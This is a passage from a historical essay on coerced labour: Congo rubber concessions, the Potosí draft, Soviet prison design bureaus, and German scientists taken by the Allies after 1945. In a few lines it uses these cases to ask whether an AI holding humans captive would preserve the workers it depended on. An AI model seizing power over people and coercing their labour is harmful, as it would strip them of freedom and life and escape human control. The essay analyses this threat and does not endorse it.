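Lowes and Montero used the same kind of design as Dell. They took health surveys from 2007 and 2014 and compared people who lived on either side of the concession borders, within 100 kilometres. Officials had defined the concessions by river basins when Europeans had barely explored the interior, and the borders match no modern political boundary.

People inside the former concessions had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling, in a region where the average was five. They scored about 26 percent lower on a measure of household possessions. Women and children ranked about 9 places lower out of 100 in height for their age.

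River basins might differ from their surroundings for other reasons. Lowes and Montero repeated the analysis for the Congo's other major basins and found weaker effects in most of them, which weakens the objection. As at Potosí, they can't show who fled at the time. People just outside the line also lived under Leopold's state and, later, under Belgian rule with its own forced labour, so the gap doesn't measure all the harm of colonial rule.

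The companies had killed or replaced chiefs who would not enforce the quotas. Lowes and Montero interviewed 520 people in Gemena, a town on the old concession border, about the villages their families came from. Chiefs in villages inside the concessions were 35 percentage points less likely to be elected, and they did less to maintain roads and schools. People from these villages trusted others more and were more willing to share money, perhaps because their families had learned to rely on one another when chiefs could not protect them.

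### Why captors ruined the people they lived on

Toledo created the draft because workers in the Andes were scarce. But a mine owner could treat them as if they were plentiful. When a carrier died or ran away, his village had to send another man or pay for one, so the owner lost almost nothing.

In the 1690s Matías Lagunez, a prosecutor at the high court in Lima, argued that the low wages of drafted men subsidised the mines, and that Potosí could not survive if it had to pay everyone what mingas (hired workers) earned. In 1697 the king ordered equal wages and smaller ore quotas. The mine owners fought the order for decades, and a decree in 1732 dropped equal pay.

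The Crown had more reason than the mine owners to care whether people survived, because a secure ruler loses future taxes when his subjects die. Toledo limited the draft to a seventh of the men at a time. But silver was worth far more to the Crown than tribute. Philip II said that one mine labourer brought in more profit than twenty tribute payers. Between the late sixteenth century and the mid-seventeenth, tribute fell from 9 to 4 percent of the royal treasury's income at Potosí. By the king's figures, the Crown could lose several taxpayers for every miner it gained and still make more money.

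Rival claims on the same villagers made things worse in some ways, because no claimant had much reason to go easy on a village when others could take whatever he left. Governors who had bought their posts from the Crown recovered the money by forcing villagers to buy useless goods at high prices. Landowners and the owners of other mines took in people who had fled the draft. According to Gil Montero and Zagalsky, this is an important reason officials did so little to stop the flight, even as Potosí's drafted workforce shrank from 14,000 to 4,000 or fewer by the end of the seventeenth century.

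But competition between employers also gave workers somewhere else to go. A man who had learned to refine silver at Potosí could earn more at a newer mine. In the eighteenth century, workers dug ore for themselves at weekends and refined it in small mills. The mine owners called them thieves, but the Crown often tolerated this because they paid tax on the silver. In the Congo concessions, each company held a monopoly in its area and held chiefs responsible for anyone who left. These companies treated people far more violently than the mine owners did. Competition therefore can't be the general explanation for harsh treatment, since workers were treated worse where they had only one possible employer.

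Short leases don't explain the treatment of workers in the Congo either, at least on paper. Abir's contract was for 30 years and Anversoise's for 50, and an owner who expected to stay for decades should have wanted healthy villages and living rubber vines. Both companies left in 1906, after only 14 years, with the vines nearly gone and critics in Europe condemning their methods.

The agents at the posts had different incentives, because their pay depended on how much rubber they delivered. An agent who eased the quota would have lost income at once, but he could leave a ruined district to his successor. The companies also had reason to hurry, because plantations in Asia were about to end the Congo's near-monopoly on natural rubber. A captor with a long lease can still act as if the lease were short if its managers profit only from this year's output, or if it expects prices to fall.

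According to the argument from dependence, an AI that needs human workers has a reason to keep a workforce. But a captor can need carriers for two centuries without needing any particular carrier. The people in most danger would be those who did simple work and were easy for the AI to replace.

### Sugar in Java

Forced labour in a simple task did not always leave a district poorer. Under the Cultivation System, which the Dutch introduced in Java in 1830, the colonial government made villages grow crops for export, including cane for sugar factories. Dell and Olken (2017), in *The Development Effects of the Extractive Colonial Economy*, compared villages on either side of the boundary of each factory's supply area. The villages that had to grow cane now have more village-owned land, more schools and better-educated people than their neighbours.

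Growers must get cane to a mill soon after cutting it, so the Dutch in Java needed factories and good transport close to the fields. Places near the old factories are still more industrial and have better infrastructure than similar places where the Dutch might have built a factory but didn't. Rubber collectors in the Congo needed only a knife and a river, and the companies there built almost nothing that would last. The Spanish built mills and reservoirs for Potosí, but these were hundreds of kilometres from many of the villages that sent men to work there.

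The Dutch ruled both sides of each boundary in Java, so the study doesn't show that colonisation made the island richer. It also can't show how the government treated the first growers, who had to plant the cane whether or not later generations would get schools.

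## Could the Soviet Union make prisoners invent?

From about 1930 to 1953 the Soviet secret police ran research and design offices where the scientists and engineers were prisoners. People called such an office a *sharashka*, from a slang term for a slapdash or crooked business. The prisoners designed bombers, boilers and biological weapons, so these offices are a good test of whether a captor can get work that requires care out of people who can't leave. The prisoners did invent things, but it is much less clear that the Soviet Union gained anything by imprisoning them.

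### How the prison offices began

Engineers were the defendants at the first Soviet show trials. Before the Shakhty trial of 1928, the police arrested 53 specialists and accused them of counter-revolution. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Russia's century of scientific autarky*, the court sentenced 11 of them to death, and the state shot five. Between 1928 and 1932, when the country was desperately short of engineers, the police arrested an estimated 2,000 (the official figure) to 7,000 of them.

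Lateral Magazine's *Science in the Sharashki* attributes the prison laboratories to distrust. The Bolsheviks suspected experts who had trained before the revolution, but the new "red specialists" lacked the experience to replace them. In prison, the older experts could work while the police watched them. A secret circular of 15 May 1930 instructed officials to put convicted "wreckers" to work on police premises, undoing the damage they had supposedly done, and to give them the books and equipment they needed.

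Leonid Ramzin, a defendant at a show trial later that year, worked in one of these offices and invented a new type of steam boiler. In 1931 the police took over a convent at Suzdal, where about nineteen specialists in plague and tularaemia soon had to develop biological weapons.

The mass arrests of 1937 and 1938 brought in many more experts. In 1938 Lavrenty Beria, who was about to take charge of the secret police, created a department to run the prison design offices. The department, renamed several times, worked mainly on weapons until 1949, when an order extended the system to civilian research. After the war some of its laboratories also used captured Germans. The police disbanded the department in 1953, the year Stalin died.

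### Tupolev's bureau

Andrei Tupolev was the Soviet Union's leading aircraft designer when the police arrested him in 1937. His aircraft had set 78 world records, according to Russian Life's *Andrey Tupolev*, and he was falsely charged with selling military secrets to the Nazis. He spent about a year in Moscow's Butyrka prison. The purge also reached the aviation institute at Kharkov and an aircraft factory in Smolensk, and many of its victims were executed, according to VVS Air War's *Aviation design in the Gulag and the development of the Tu-2* (2016).

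Stalin soon found he needed the survivors. In late 1938 he authorised a prison camp at Bolshevo, near Moscow, where designers would develop new bombers. They became Central Design Bureau 29 (TsKB-29), which later moved into the city.

Much of what we know about life in the bureau comes from Leonid Kerber, who designed radio equipment for aircraft. According to Iofe Center's *Kerber Leonid Lvovich*, the police arrested him in April 1938, and in August a police board sentenced him to eight years for sabotage and agitation. He went to a camp in the northern region of Arkhangelsk and reached TsKB-29 in early 1940. In 1973 he wrote a biography of Tupolev. According to the history site HistoryNet, the Soviet authorities suppressed much of it, but an uncensored edition later came out in English as *Stalin's Aviation Gulag*. Kerber was Tupolev's friend and wrote more than thirty years after the events,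 so the book is better evidence for the bureau's routine than for who said what.

According to Kerber, the police asked Tupolev to list the specialists he needed. Tupolev feared that naming a free man would get him arrested, so he listed only people he believed were already in custody. The prisoners slept in the building where they worked, ate far better than they had in the camps, and exercised in a cage on the roof. They saw their families only briefly and under guard.

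Vladimir Petlyakov's team, one of several there, designed a high-altitude fighter, which the government then told them to turn into a dive bomber, the Pe-2. Soviet factories built more than 11,000 of them. The government released Petlyakov in 1940.

The policemen in charge could guard the prisoners, but they knew little about aircraft. Kerber writes that Beria demanded a four-engine dive bomber, while Tupolev argued instead for a smaller, faster aircraft with two engines. Stalin sided with Tupolev, and the smaller aircraft became the Tu-2. The work was much easier to check once a prototype existed, because a test pilot could measure its speed and range.

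Aircraft design therefore comes close to a test between Dari-Mattiacci's theory of rewards and Fenoaltea's, because it needs great care but produces a result that anyone can measure. The police offered rewards, as Fenoaltea's theory predicts, although on Dari-Mattiacci's they could have relied on threats and checked the work with test flights. The prototype of the Tu-2 first flew in January 1941, Kerber was free by 5 May, and Tupolev was freed in July.

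This supports Fenoaltea only modestly. A prototype took a long time to build, and the police had no simple measure of progress until it flew. Germany had also invaded in June, which gave Stalin another reason to release Tupolev.

The state lost very little by freeing these men. Kerber stayed at TsKB-29 as a civilian employee and by 1953 was one of Tupolev's deputies. He could hardly have taken his skills elsewhere, since the state employed every aircraft designer in the country.

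The Tu-2's success brought Tupolev honours but did not guarantee its production. Vintage Aviation News' *Today in Aviation History* reports that the first regiment to fly the Tu-2 in combat thought highly of it. Stalin halted production anyway because he wanted factories to prioritise fighters and single-engined attack aircraft. Tupolev still won a Stalin Prize for the design in 1943. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, his bureau's first big task after the war was to copy the American B-29, several of which had made emergency landings near Vladivostok.

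### From the gold mine to the drawing board

Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme, came to TsKB-29 from a gold mine. He had started building rockets in the early 1930s and became deputy director of the state's new rocket institute in 1933. He then quarrelled with the director, Ivan Kleymenov, who demoted him and gave his post to Georgy Langemak.

The demotion probably saved Korolev's life. In the purge the police shot Kleymenov and Langemak, while Korolev got ten years and went to Kolyma, in the far north-east. According to HistoryNet, interrogators broke his jaw, he dug for gold twelve hours a day, and he lost all his teeth to scurvy. Soon after Germany invaded Poland in 1939, the authorities brought him back to Moscow, cut his sentence to eight years at a new trial, and sent him to work under Tupolev, his old teacher.

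At the mine, Korolev's skill had not protected him, because a rocket designer was worth no more there than any other labourer. He became valuable again only when someone in Moscow picked him out, and even then the state put him to work on a bomber. He returned to rockets in 1942 at another prison bureau, in Kazan, and was freed in 1944. The government later kept his name secret and called him only the "Chief Designer", but *Soviet rocket man was known in West* (Siddiqi, 2008) shows that several Western analysts worked out who he was.

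### Rewards in ordinary camps

A sharashka could motivate people with small comforts because the alternative was so bad. Borodkin and Ertz report in *Coercion versus Motivation* that about a quarter of all prisoners in the camps died each year in 1942 and 1943. At that rate, someone who spent both years in an average camp had a 44 percent chance of dying. Kerber and Korolev would both still have been serving their sentences in those years. In the terms of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the state had made refusal so terrible that a bed and regular meals were a generous reward.

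The true risk of dying may have been higher than the official figures. *From Bounded to Juxtapositional* (David-Fox, 2016) cites research by Golfo Alexopoulos showing that camps released many prisoners who were close to death, which kept those deaths out of the statistics.

Ordinary camps used rewards too. Borodkin and Ertz studied Norilsk, an Arctic camp that mined and smelted nickel and held 92,000 prisoners at its peak in 1951. Prisoners who exceeded their work quota got better food, and those who fell short got less. This could backfire, because hungry workers grew weaker and missed the quota again. Managers often applied the rule to a whole work brigade to give prisoners a reason to push one another. They also fought constantly against *tufta*, work that prisoners only pretended to do.

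Norilsk had a much lower death rate than other camps, 5.5 percent a year in 1942 and 1943. Former prisoners said the food and housing were slightly better there. But doctors had also screened prisoners before sending them north, so part of the difference comes from the selection of healthier prisoners.

The most valuable reward was time off the sentence, which prisoners earned through work credits if they did well. Beria abolished the credits in 1939. As the turnover argument would lead us to expect, he complained that the best prisoners were leaving after serving a half or a third of their terms.

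Credits returned to Norilsk in 1950, and the managers immediately had trouble applying them to engineers. Unlike miners, engineers had no personal norms, so their credits depended on how far the whole plant exceeded its nickel target. The plant had never beaten that target by more than 4 percent. On the original scale, an engineer in the metal shops could therefore earn at most half a day's credit for each day worked. The director, V. S. Zverev, proposed up to two days' credit per day worked when the plant met its plan, and up to three if it also met targets for costs, productivity and accidents. He put his scale into effect before Moscow approved it.

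Cash mattered less, at least until 1950. In 1942 an imprisoned engineer named Gayevsky suggested an improvement that saved 185,100 rubles. He received 100 rubles, a note in his personal file and the right to engineers' meals. Judging by his memoir, the meals mattered more to him than the money.

Norilsk began to pay prisoners regular wages in 1950. Two years later, inspectors called the wages a major incentive, and the camp's deputy director wrote that skilled prisoners in particular were working much more efficiently. This fits the theory that rewards matter most in work that requires a lot of care. But the credits had also come back within weeks of the new wages, so we can't tell from these reports whether the wages or the credits made the difference.

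The camp also kept many prisoners working after their release. In 1950 its production plants had 25,000 "free" workers, but only about a fifth were really free. Most of the others were former prisoners, and many could not leave the city. When Gayevsky finished his sentence in 1947, his certificate named Norilsk as his "chosen" place of residence, and he went back to the same job.

### Rescue or repair?

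If we take the arrests as given, there is a strong case that the sharashka rescued people. Kerber and Korolev were both doing general labour in camps, and a transfer may well have saved their lives. Most imprisoned specialists were never transferred. Norilsk held 1,200 of them in 1940, and only 623 worked in their own field. When war came in 1941, the managers removed prisoners from responsible posts, either for security or to make room for party officials who wanted to avoid the front. They began to use specialists properly again in 1943.

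The police did become better at searching the camps for skilled prisoners. By August 1945 they had picked 2,295 prisoners for their experience in mining, chemistry and technical work and gathered them at a uranium plant in Central Asia.

The rescue looks much less impressive compared with leaving people alone. Tupolev was already designing record-breaking aircraft for the state when it arrested him, and nothing suggests that he needed to be imprisoned to continue. He lost about a year of design work, Kerber lost nearly two, and Korolev lost about four years of work on rockets. The state permanently lost what Kleymenov and Langemak knew.

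The Soviet Union could get modern aircraft without locking up the people who designed them. Free designers were also producing good aircraft at the time, and Alexander Yakovlev's bureau took over the factory at Omsk to build its fighters when Tupolev's bureau moved out. This isn't a clean comparison of freedom with force, because free designers knew that the police could arrest them too. Prison may have speeded up the work by putting good designers in one building, giving their projects priority and keeping them at their desks, but Stalin could have given a free bureau the same priority.

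The "repair" reading therefore explains TsKB-29 better. It fits the mines less well, because coercion there did give the state labour it would otherwise have had to buy. The police could send an arrested geologist to the Arctic, but a free one could refuse to go, and by the late 1940s Norilsk had to offer volunteers double pay and a six-month paid holiday after two and a half years.

This endangered people with useful skills. David-Fox summarises research by Asif Siddiqi, the main historian of the sharashki, who found that the secret police targeted some professions because the Gulag, the administration that ran the camps, could use them. In effect, they "recruited" geologists by arresting them. Officials believed forced labour cost almost nothing, but the state had to pay for guards and lost the work that prisoners had done before their arrest. David-Fox leaves open how far the demand for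 labour drove arrests in general. Most victims of the terror had no rare skill, so the demand for experts can't be the whole explanation.

According to VVS Air War, the people purged from the aviation industry remained officially guilty until 1954 or 1955, even if they had been released and regardless of what they had designed during the war.

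## What did the victors of 1945 gain from German scientists?

The engineers in the sharashki worked for the government that had arrested them. In 1945 the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France began to compete for experts who had worked for Germany during the war. They especially wanted the team behind the V-2, a ballistic missile that Germany had built with forced labour from concentration camps, but they also looked for specialists in nuclear physics, jet engines, optics and chemistry.

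According to Hagmann's *Physicists as reparations?* (2023), American officials had two aims, which they called "exploitation" and "denial". Exploitation meant using what the Germans knew, and denial meant keeping the Germans away from the Soviet Union and other countries. An American list from 1949 named Austrian scientists whom officials wanted to stop from returning home "at all costs", because Vienna lay inside the Soviet zone. The list included the physicists Lise Meitner, Erwin Schrödinger and Wolfgang Pauli. The United States wanted such people out of Soviet reach even if it had no work for them.

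### Rival offers

Competition between the victors gave the best-known experts a choice of whom to work for. Wernher von Braun, who had led the development of the V-2, surrendered to the Americans with most of his senior colleagues. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists* quotes one engineer as saying that they despised the French, were "mortally afraid" of the Soviets and doubted that the British could afford them. The Soviet engineer Boris Chertok sent people into the American zone to offer large salaries, food and the chance to stay in Germany. Von Braun's team had asked the Americans for the chance to stay but did not get it.

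Few of them accepted. The most important one who did was Helmut Gröttrup, an expert on V-2 guidance. The Soviets paid him the equivalent of $1,250 a month, evicted a merchant to give him a house, and put him in charge of hundreds of Germans at Bleicherode, near the old V-2 factory.

Less prominent experts could offer their services or hide their qualifications until they knew what the Allies intended. Most offered their services, according to Mick's *Serving Two Dictators* (2010), partly because the Allies could feed them. The physicist Heinz Barwich chose to go to the Soviet Union because he had no job, three small children and a fourth on the way.

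So far, the Germans' experience supports the prediction that experts do best when two rival powers want them. But the Soviet Union then found a cheaper way to keep them than bidding against the Americans.

### The night of 21 October 1946

On 13 May 1946 Stalin signed a secret order to move all ballistic missile work and the German experts to the Soviet Union by the end of the year. Ivan Serov, who ran the secret police in the Soviet zone, planned the removal and code-named it Osoaviakhim. Aviation of World War II, a history site, reports that Serov told the heads of the design offices to list their most useful specialists and tell no one, so that nobody would flee to the west. RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow* puts 2,200 people on the final list, more than half of them in aviation and related fields.

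Soldiers went to their homes on the night of 21 to 22 October. At each house an officer with an interpreter woke the family, told them to pack and promised a five-year contract in the Soviet Union. The operation used 2,500 security officers and 92 trains. Mick counts about 2,300 experts taken that night and about 3,000 between 1945 and 1947. With their families, the total may have reached 7,000. Only about 500 of these were rocket engineers and their relatives.

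Gröttrup asked when he could go home. Dmitry Ustinov, the minister responsible for missiles, joked that he could leave as soon as he could fly around the world in a rocket.

Most of the deportees had already been working voluntarily for the Soviet Union in Germany, and a minority had been willing to move for a limited time. So the Soviets used force mainly to stop them from leaving for another employer. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the deportation was a heavy use of "guns", since it sharply lowered what a German engineer could get by refusing. It also lost the Soviets some goodwill, because the deportees regarded it as a breach of contract. Gröttrup dictated a letter of protest on the train.

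### Contracts and custody in America

The American programme began in July 1945 as Overcast, with the stated aim of shortening the war against Japan. It later became Paperclip, after the paper clips on the candidates' files. Hagmann reports that 642 foreign specialists entered the United States under Paperclip and related programmes by the end of 1952. He also cites the historian Michael Neufeld's estimate of about 900 from Germany and Austria.

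The Americans used some force, but much less. The Western powers sometimes detained specialists to pressure them, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Operation Ossawakim*. American and British intelligence also traded experts. The Americans got Alexander Smakula, the inventor of antireflective coatings, by giving the British another crystal specialist.

Even volunteers were treated almost like prisoners when they arrived. Hans Ziegler, who had developed fuses for the German army, came to an army laboratory at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, in 1947. He had no valid visa and remained in military custody. An officer reported regularly on his behaviour at work and outside it, and investigators checked his letters. In 1949 another officer took him across the bridge at Niagara Falls into Canada and back, so that he could enter the United States legally.

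But specialists could turn the Americans down, and some did because they wanted to rebuild research in Germany. The physicist Georg Joos went home after a few years. Kurt Lehovec, a semiconductor physicist at Fort Monmouth, asked to leave government work for a better salary in industry and joined an electrical company in 1952.

People who might have faced awkward questions in Germany about their pasts had an extra reason to accept an American contract. Membership of the Nazi Party did not disqualify a candidate. Officials had some candidates' security reports rewritten to play down their Nazi records, as the journalist Linda Hunt showed in the 1980s. A German court dropped its denazification case against Ziegler because he had already left the country.

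### Gröttrup's group, year by year

The secret *Memorandum of D. F. Ustinov to L. P. Beria on the Use of German Specialists* (1951) lists what the rocket specialists had done each year.

In 1947 the German specialists restored the V-2's technical documents, set up machinery from Germany and helped assemble ten rockets from German parts. That autumn some of the specialists went to Kapustin Yar, a new test range near Kazakhstan, for the first launches. At least one rocket strayed as far as 180 kilometres from its planned path, according to War on the Rocks, and the Soviets still depended on the Germans for guidance expertise.

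About half the group already lived on Gorodomlya, an island in Lake Seliger, 320 kilometres north-west of Moscow. They had a school, a tennis court and a café, but they lived behind barbed wire and could leave only with a permit and an escort. RussianSpaceWeb reports that on 31 August 1946 the ministry ordered the creation of the island branch to employ the Germans while keeping them away from the main institute's work. The ministry therefore decided to isolate them nearly two months before it deported them, so it can't have been responding to poor work or disloyalty in the Soviet Union.

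In 1948 most of the others moved to the island. The group designed an improved V-2, which it called the G-1 and the Soviets called the R-10. Ustinov gives its range as 800 kilometres. A declassified CIA report, *Rocket and Aircraft Development at Branch No. 1, Institute 88, Gorodomlya Island*, describes an early plan for half the rockets to land within 300 metres of the target at a range of 300 kilometres. When officials came to review the project in December, Gröttrup told them it was pointless to continue unless his team could do experiments. The review was favourable, but the Soviets never built the rocket.

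Korolev, the former prisoner now designing missiles in Moscow, was promoting his own R-2 at the time. Like the G-1, it had a longer range than the V-2 and a warhead that separated from the rocket. Chertok, a friend, recalled that Korolev had seen the Germans as possible competitors from the beginning.

In 1949 the group designed the R-14, which was to carry three tons for 3,000 kilometres, and a winged missile with the same range. Ustinov wrote that the designs were too bulky and left problems of aerodynamics, stability and fuel supply unsolved.

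In 1950 the Germans built a radio-corrected guidance system for the V-2, along with simulators and wind-tunnel equipment that the main institute used. Gröttrup resigned as leader at the end of the year, hoping that none of his colleagues would agree to replace him, but Johannes Hoch, a flight-control specialist, accepted. Four days later, the Soviets moved Hoch and five of his supporters to Moscow to work on anti-aircraft missiles.

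After the secret work on the island ended in 1951, the Germans made measuring instruments, and some of them designed boat engines. On 1 October, 166 specialists and 289 relatives were still on the island. Ustinov, whose own ministry had isolated the specialists, told Beria that they no longer gave substantial help because they had been cut off from modern science and technology for so long.

### Why the captives stopped inventing

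The deportees had high salaries and better housing than many Soviet citizens. Kurt Magnus, one of the rocket specialists, called these conditions a "Gulag-de-luxe". For the first two or three years, many of them worked hard because they thought they could go home once they met the plan. Ferdinand Brandner, an aircraft engine designer and former ardent Nazi, imposed a strict work routine on his department for this reason.

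When the German scientists finished a project, the Soviets gave them a bonus and another project. Many concluded that good ideas would only lengthen their stay. Mick finds that after 1949 many of the leading scientists refused new responsibilities, and most of the others did what their jobs required without suggesting anything new. Specialists who agreed to work on a new anti-aircraft system did get home several years later than the last of those who had refused.

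Under Fenoaltea's theory, captors should use rewards to motivate work like this, and the Soviets did offer them. But most of the Germans wanted to leave, and the Soviets couldn't let the most useful people go without losing their work. Tupolev's case had been simpler, because he kept working for the Soviet state after it released him from prison.

Punishment didn't solve the problem either. In 1949 thirteen specialists at one institute stayed away from work for a week after their contracts ran out, and nobody punished them. The following year, a court gave two alleged ringleaders of a half-day strike 25 years each. Sentences like that could discourage strikes, but as Mick points out, nobody can tell whether a scientist who offers no new ideas has none or is withholding them.

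It is also hard to tell from the historical evidence whether the German experts deliberately held back. Those who had worked on Stalin's missiles had good reason to write in their memoirs that they had. Soviet records give them some support. In December 1949, a factory director complained that his key experts had stopped making suggestions. But they hadn't seen current research for three years and might have run out of useful ideas anyway.

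### How long did the Soviet Union need them?

The answer depends on which event we take as the end of the need.

| Event | Date | Time since the deportation |
|---|---|---|
| First launch of a V-2 assembled from German parts | October 1947 | 1 year |
| First copy made entirely from Soviet parts | 1948 | About 2 years |
| Soviet engineers perfect the copy | 1950 | About 4 years |
| Ustinov reports that the Germans no longer help much | October 1951 | 5 years |
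| Gröttrup goes home | November 1953 | 7 years |
| Last guidance specialists go home, according to NSA | 1956 or later | About 10 years or more |

The Soviets therefore depended on the Germans for rockets for about four or five years. Even this may be too long, since Korolev and the engine designer Valentin Glushko believed from the start that they could improve on the V-2 without foreign help, but Stalin insisted on copying it first. On the other hand, the Germans had already helped the Soviets at Bleicherode for more than a year before the deportation, so the true learning time was longer.

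The Soviet Union held the German scientists after it no longer needed them. By about 1950 the ministries wanted to get rid of the Germans, who were expensive to pay and isolate. But leading scientists knew too much about recent Soviet work, so the government made them wait one to five years after they finished their original projects. Aircraft specialists had a shorter wait. A declassified CIA report describes trains bringing them back to East Germany in January and February 1952.

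Sources disagree about when the last German rocket specialists left the Soviet Union. Siddiqi, in *Documenting the Soviet ICBM Program*, writes that all the Germans were home by 1953. *Early History of the Soviet Missile Program (1945-1953)*, declassified by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, says the Soviets held a group of guidance specialists until at least 1956. Smithsonian Magazine reports that a few guidance experts stayed behind in 1953 and moved to Moscow, which makes the NSA's account more likely.

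The time the Germans saved the Soviets is harder to estimate. The NSA's history concludes that they let the Soviets "leap years ahead" of where they would otherwise have been. But Chertok wrote that the R-7, the rocket that launched Sputnik in 1957, had no German "birth marks". Olaf Przybilski, a historian in Dresden, disagrees because the R-7's cone shape resembles one that Gröttrup's team had proposed.

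A similar shape is weak evidence, because engineers facing the same aerodynamic problem may well reach the same answer. The NSA's verdict may also be unreliable, because most of what the West knew about Soviet rockets in the 1950s came, as Siddiqi notes, from interviews with returning Germans, and the Soviets had kept them away from the best Soviet work. For instance, the NSA credits the R-10 with a heavier payload than the V-2's, while Ustinov gives it 250 kilograms, a little over a quarter of the weight of the V-2's warhead.

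Ustinov, who had seen both sides of the work, wrote that the Germans had helped considerably in restoring the V-2, especially at first, and that Soviet designers had used some of their later studies. He may have wanted to flatter his own engineers, but the NSA agrees with him about the early help. The captives probably saved the Soviets a good deal of time in copying the V-2, but much less in designing the rockets that followed.

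### Uranium and centrifuges

The Soviet atomic project had recruited or taken its Germans earlier, mostly in 1945. Some would have preferred to work elsewhere. Manfred von Ardenne, who ran a private laboratory in Berlin, had written to the Americans to offer his services, but the Red Army reached the city first. He later claimed to have joined the project to secure peace through a balance of power, which Mick finds hard to believe.

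Nikolaus Riehl made the most direct contribution to the Soviet bomb. He had run uranium production for a German company during the war, and in the Soviet Union he led a group that made pure uranium metal at Elektrostal, near Moscow. The Soviets needed uranium to fuel the reactor that made plutonium for their first bomb, which exploded in August 1949. The CIA devoted a report to Riehl's group, *Contributions of German Scientists to the Atomic Energy Program* (1957).

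The Soviets admitted that the uranium they seized around the end of the war saved them at least a year. That estimate is for the material, not for the German scientists' work. The two are hard to separate because Riehl's group helped turn uranium into usable metal, but the captives don't deserve credit for the whole year. The Soviets also had capable physicists of their own and a stolen description of the American bomb.

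After the test the government made Riehl a Hero of Socialist Labour, one of its highest honours. It did not let him leave until 1955. In his last years there he refused new scientific tasks and encouraged his colleagues to do the same.

Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, joined a team under the German physicist Max Steenbeck on the Black Sea coast. They developed a light, fast-spinning centrifuge that separates the kind of uranium needed for bombs and power stations from the rest. Their work came too late for the first Soviet bomb, but Soviet engineers took over the design and were still using it to enrich uranium on a large scale decades after the captives were released.

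Zippe went home in 1956 and rebuilt the centrifuge from memory at the University of Virginia a few years later. The Soviets had delayed his release so that his knowledge would go out of date, but the West still had nothing as good. After he left, they could keep using the centrifuge but could not stop him from sharing the design.

### Why the Americans kept their Germans

At first, von Braun's group wasn't obviously better placed than Gröttrup's, which worked for the Soviets. Mick points out that in 1946 the Soviets were putting huge resources into rockets, while the United States had no programme for future development. Gröttrup also had more influence over his work that year than von Braun had over his.

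Von Braun later supervised the construction of the Saturn V, the rocket that took Americans to the Moon. Kurt Debus, another veteran of the V-2, directed launches for the Apollo programme. Specialists in other fields had similar careers. Ziegler became a citizen in 1954 and eventually ran a research laboratory with 400 staff. Harold Zahl, who had directed research at Fort Monmouth, wrote that 11 of the first 16 specialists to arrive there were still at the laboratory twenty years later, all in very high positions.

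The Americans had vacancies to fill because many physicists had left government laboratories after the war for universities and companies, and there were too few graduates to replace them. In the Soviet Union, Korolev and Glushko wanted the Germans' projects for themselves, and new Russian engineers were learning the work alongside the Germans.

The Americans also had a reason to keep German experts they could have done without, since any who went back to Germany or Austria might end up working for the Soviets. The Soviet Union could send its German experts to East Germany, which it controlled, but Gröttrup and others soon moved from there to the West.

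Whether captors decided to keep or release experts also affected how useful the experts could be. A captor that plans to send an expert home has to keep new secrets from him, so his knowledge goes out of date and the captor has less reason to keep him. The Americans could let a future citizen work on their newest projects, which made him more valuable. The Soviets had no plan to integrate their Germans. Even Hoch, who applied for Soviet citizenship and tried to join the Communist Party, worked under the secret police chief's son until his own early death.

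The two groups differed from the start, however. Von Braun brought most of the senior V-2 team with him, and they had chosen the Americans. Only a few of the Germans on Gorodomlya had worked at Peenemünde, where Germany developed the rocket. Some of the difference in their careers probably reflects who they were and how willingly they came.

### What was the knowledge worth?

The Soviets and their supporters valued the patents, documents, industrial secrets and people that the United States took from Germany at $10 billion. John Gimbel, the main historian of these American "intellectual reparations", admitted that he could not value them precisely, but thought the figure was probably "not far from the mark" (quoted in O'Reagan's *Science, Technology, and Know-How*, 2014). If he was right, the Americans took about as much from Germany as the Soviets did in factories and equipment.

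O'Reagan doubts that a total like $10 billion means much. American companies were keen to send investigators to Germany, but were often disappointed by what they found. Copying a blueprint also leaves the owner with the original, unlike dismantling a factory. Raymond Stokes, who studied the chemical industry, concluded that the transfers had fulfilled neither the Allies' hopes nor the Germans' fears. The $10 billion also covers far more than the experts, so we can't use it to judge what holding them was worth.

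The historian Norman Naimark argues in *The Russians in Germany* that the Soviets were particularly dependent on German know-how. This would help explain why they took whole teams while the Western Allies relied more on documents. But Ustinov's report suggests that, in rocketry at least, the Soviets could soon manage without German know-how.

The British had hoped to learn German methods from patents and blueprints, but found that much of the skill was tacit, and turned increasingly to people who had it. French officials thought that technology depended so much on its surroundings that they would gain little by moving German scientists or equipment, so they left many experts in place and set up joint research centres.

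Two other episodes give some idea of how foreign knowledge affects invention. During the First World War, the American government seized 4,706 German-owned patents and licensed 1,246 of them to American firms. In the fields with licences, patenting by American inventors later rose by an additional 20 percent. Moser, Voena and Waldinger, in *German Jewish Emigrés and U.S. Invention*, studied chemists who had fled the Nazis and found that American patenting rose by 31 percent in the refugees' fields compared with the fields of other German chemists.

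Neither figure applies directly to the experts of 1945, many of whom worked on secret weapons that nobody would patent. The refugee study is still useful because it shows that the increase came from refugees attracting new researchers to their fields, rather than making the existing ones more productive. Ziegler could also attract researchers, since he advised the army on recruiting and travelled to Europe to hire young scientists. Gröttrup, on his island, couldn't even collaborate with the rocket designers in Moscow.

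## Did being useful protect people whom the Nazi state meant to kill?

The Nazi state often killed people whose labour it badly needed, whereas the victors of 1945 kept some German experts alive and well paid long after running out of work for them. About thirteen million people did forced labour for Germany during the war, according to the historian Peter Hayes in *Forced and Slave Labor in Nazi-Dominated Europe* (Hayes, Allen and colleagues, 2004). Most of them were not Jewish. The National WWII Museum's *Nazi Forced Labor Policy in Eastern Europe* reports that foreigners made up a fifth of Germany's workforce in August 1944. By then the SS, which ran the concentration camps, had killed most of the Jews within its reach, including many whom German factories and army depots had asked to keep.

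Under the argument from dependence, other motives may still outweigh a captor's need for workers. An AI may never have comparable motives, but German officials argued about this conflict in writing, so we can see what happened when someone pointed out that the victims were useful.

### Soviet prisoners of war

Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, expecting to win within months. Its planners meant to feed the army from Soviet farmland and accepted that millions would starve as a result. Mędykowski (2018), in *Macht Arbeit Frei?*, writes that about 2.8 million Soviet prisoners of war had died by February 1942 from hunger and a lack of shelter and sanitation. The historian Christian Streit puts the deaths by then lower, at about 2 million, or roughly six in ten of the 3.35 million soldiers captured in 1941.

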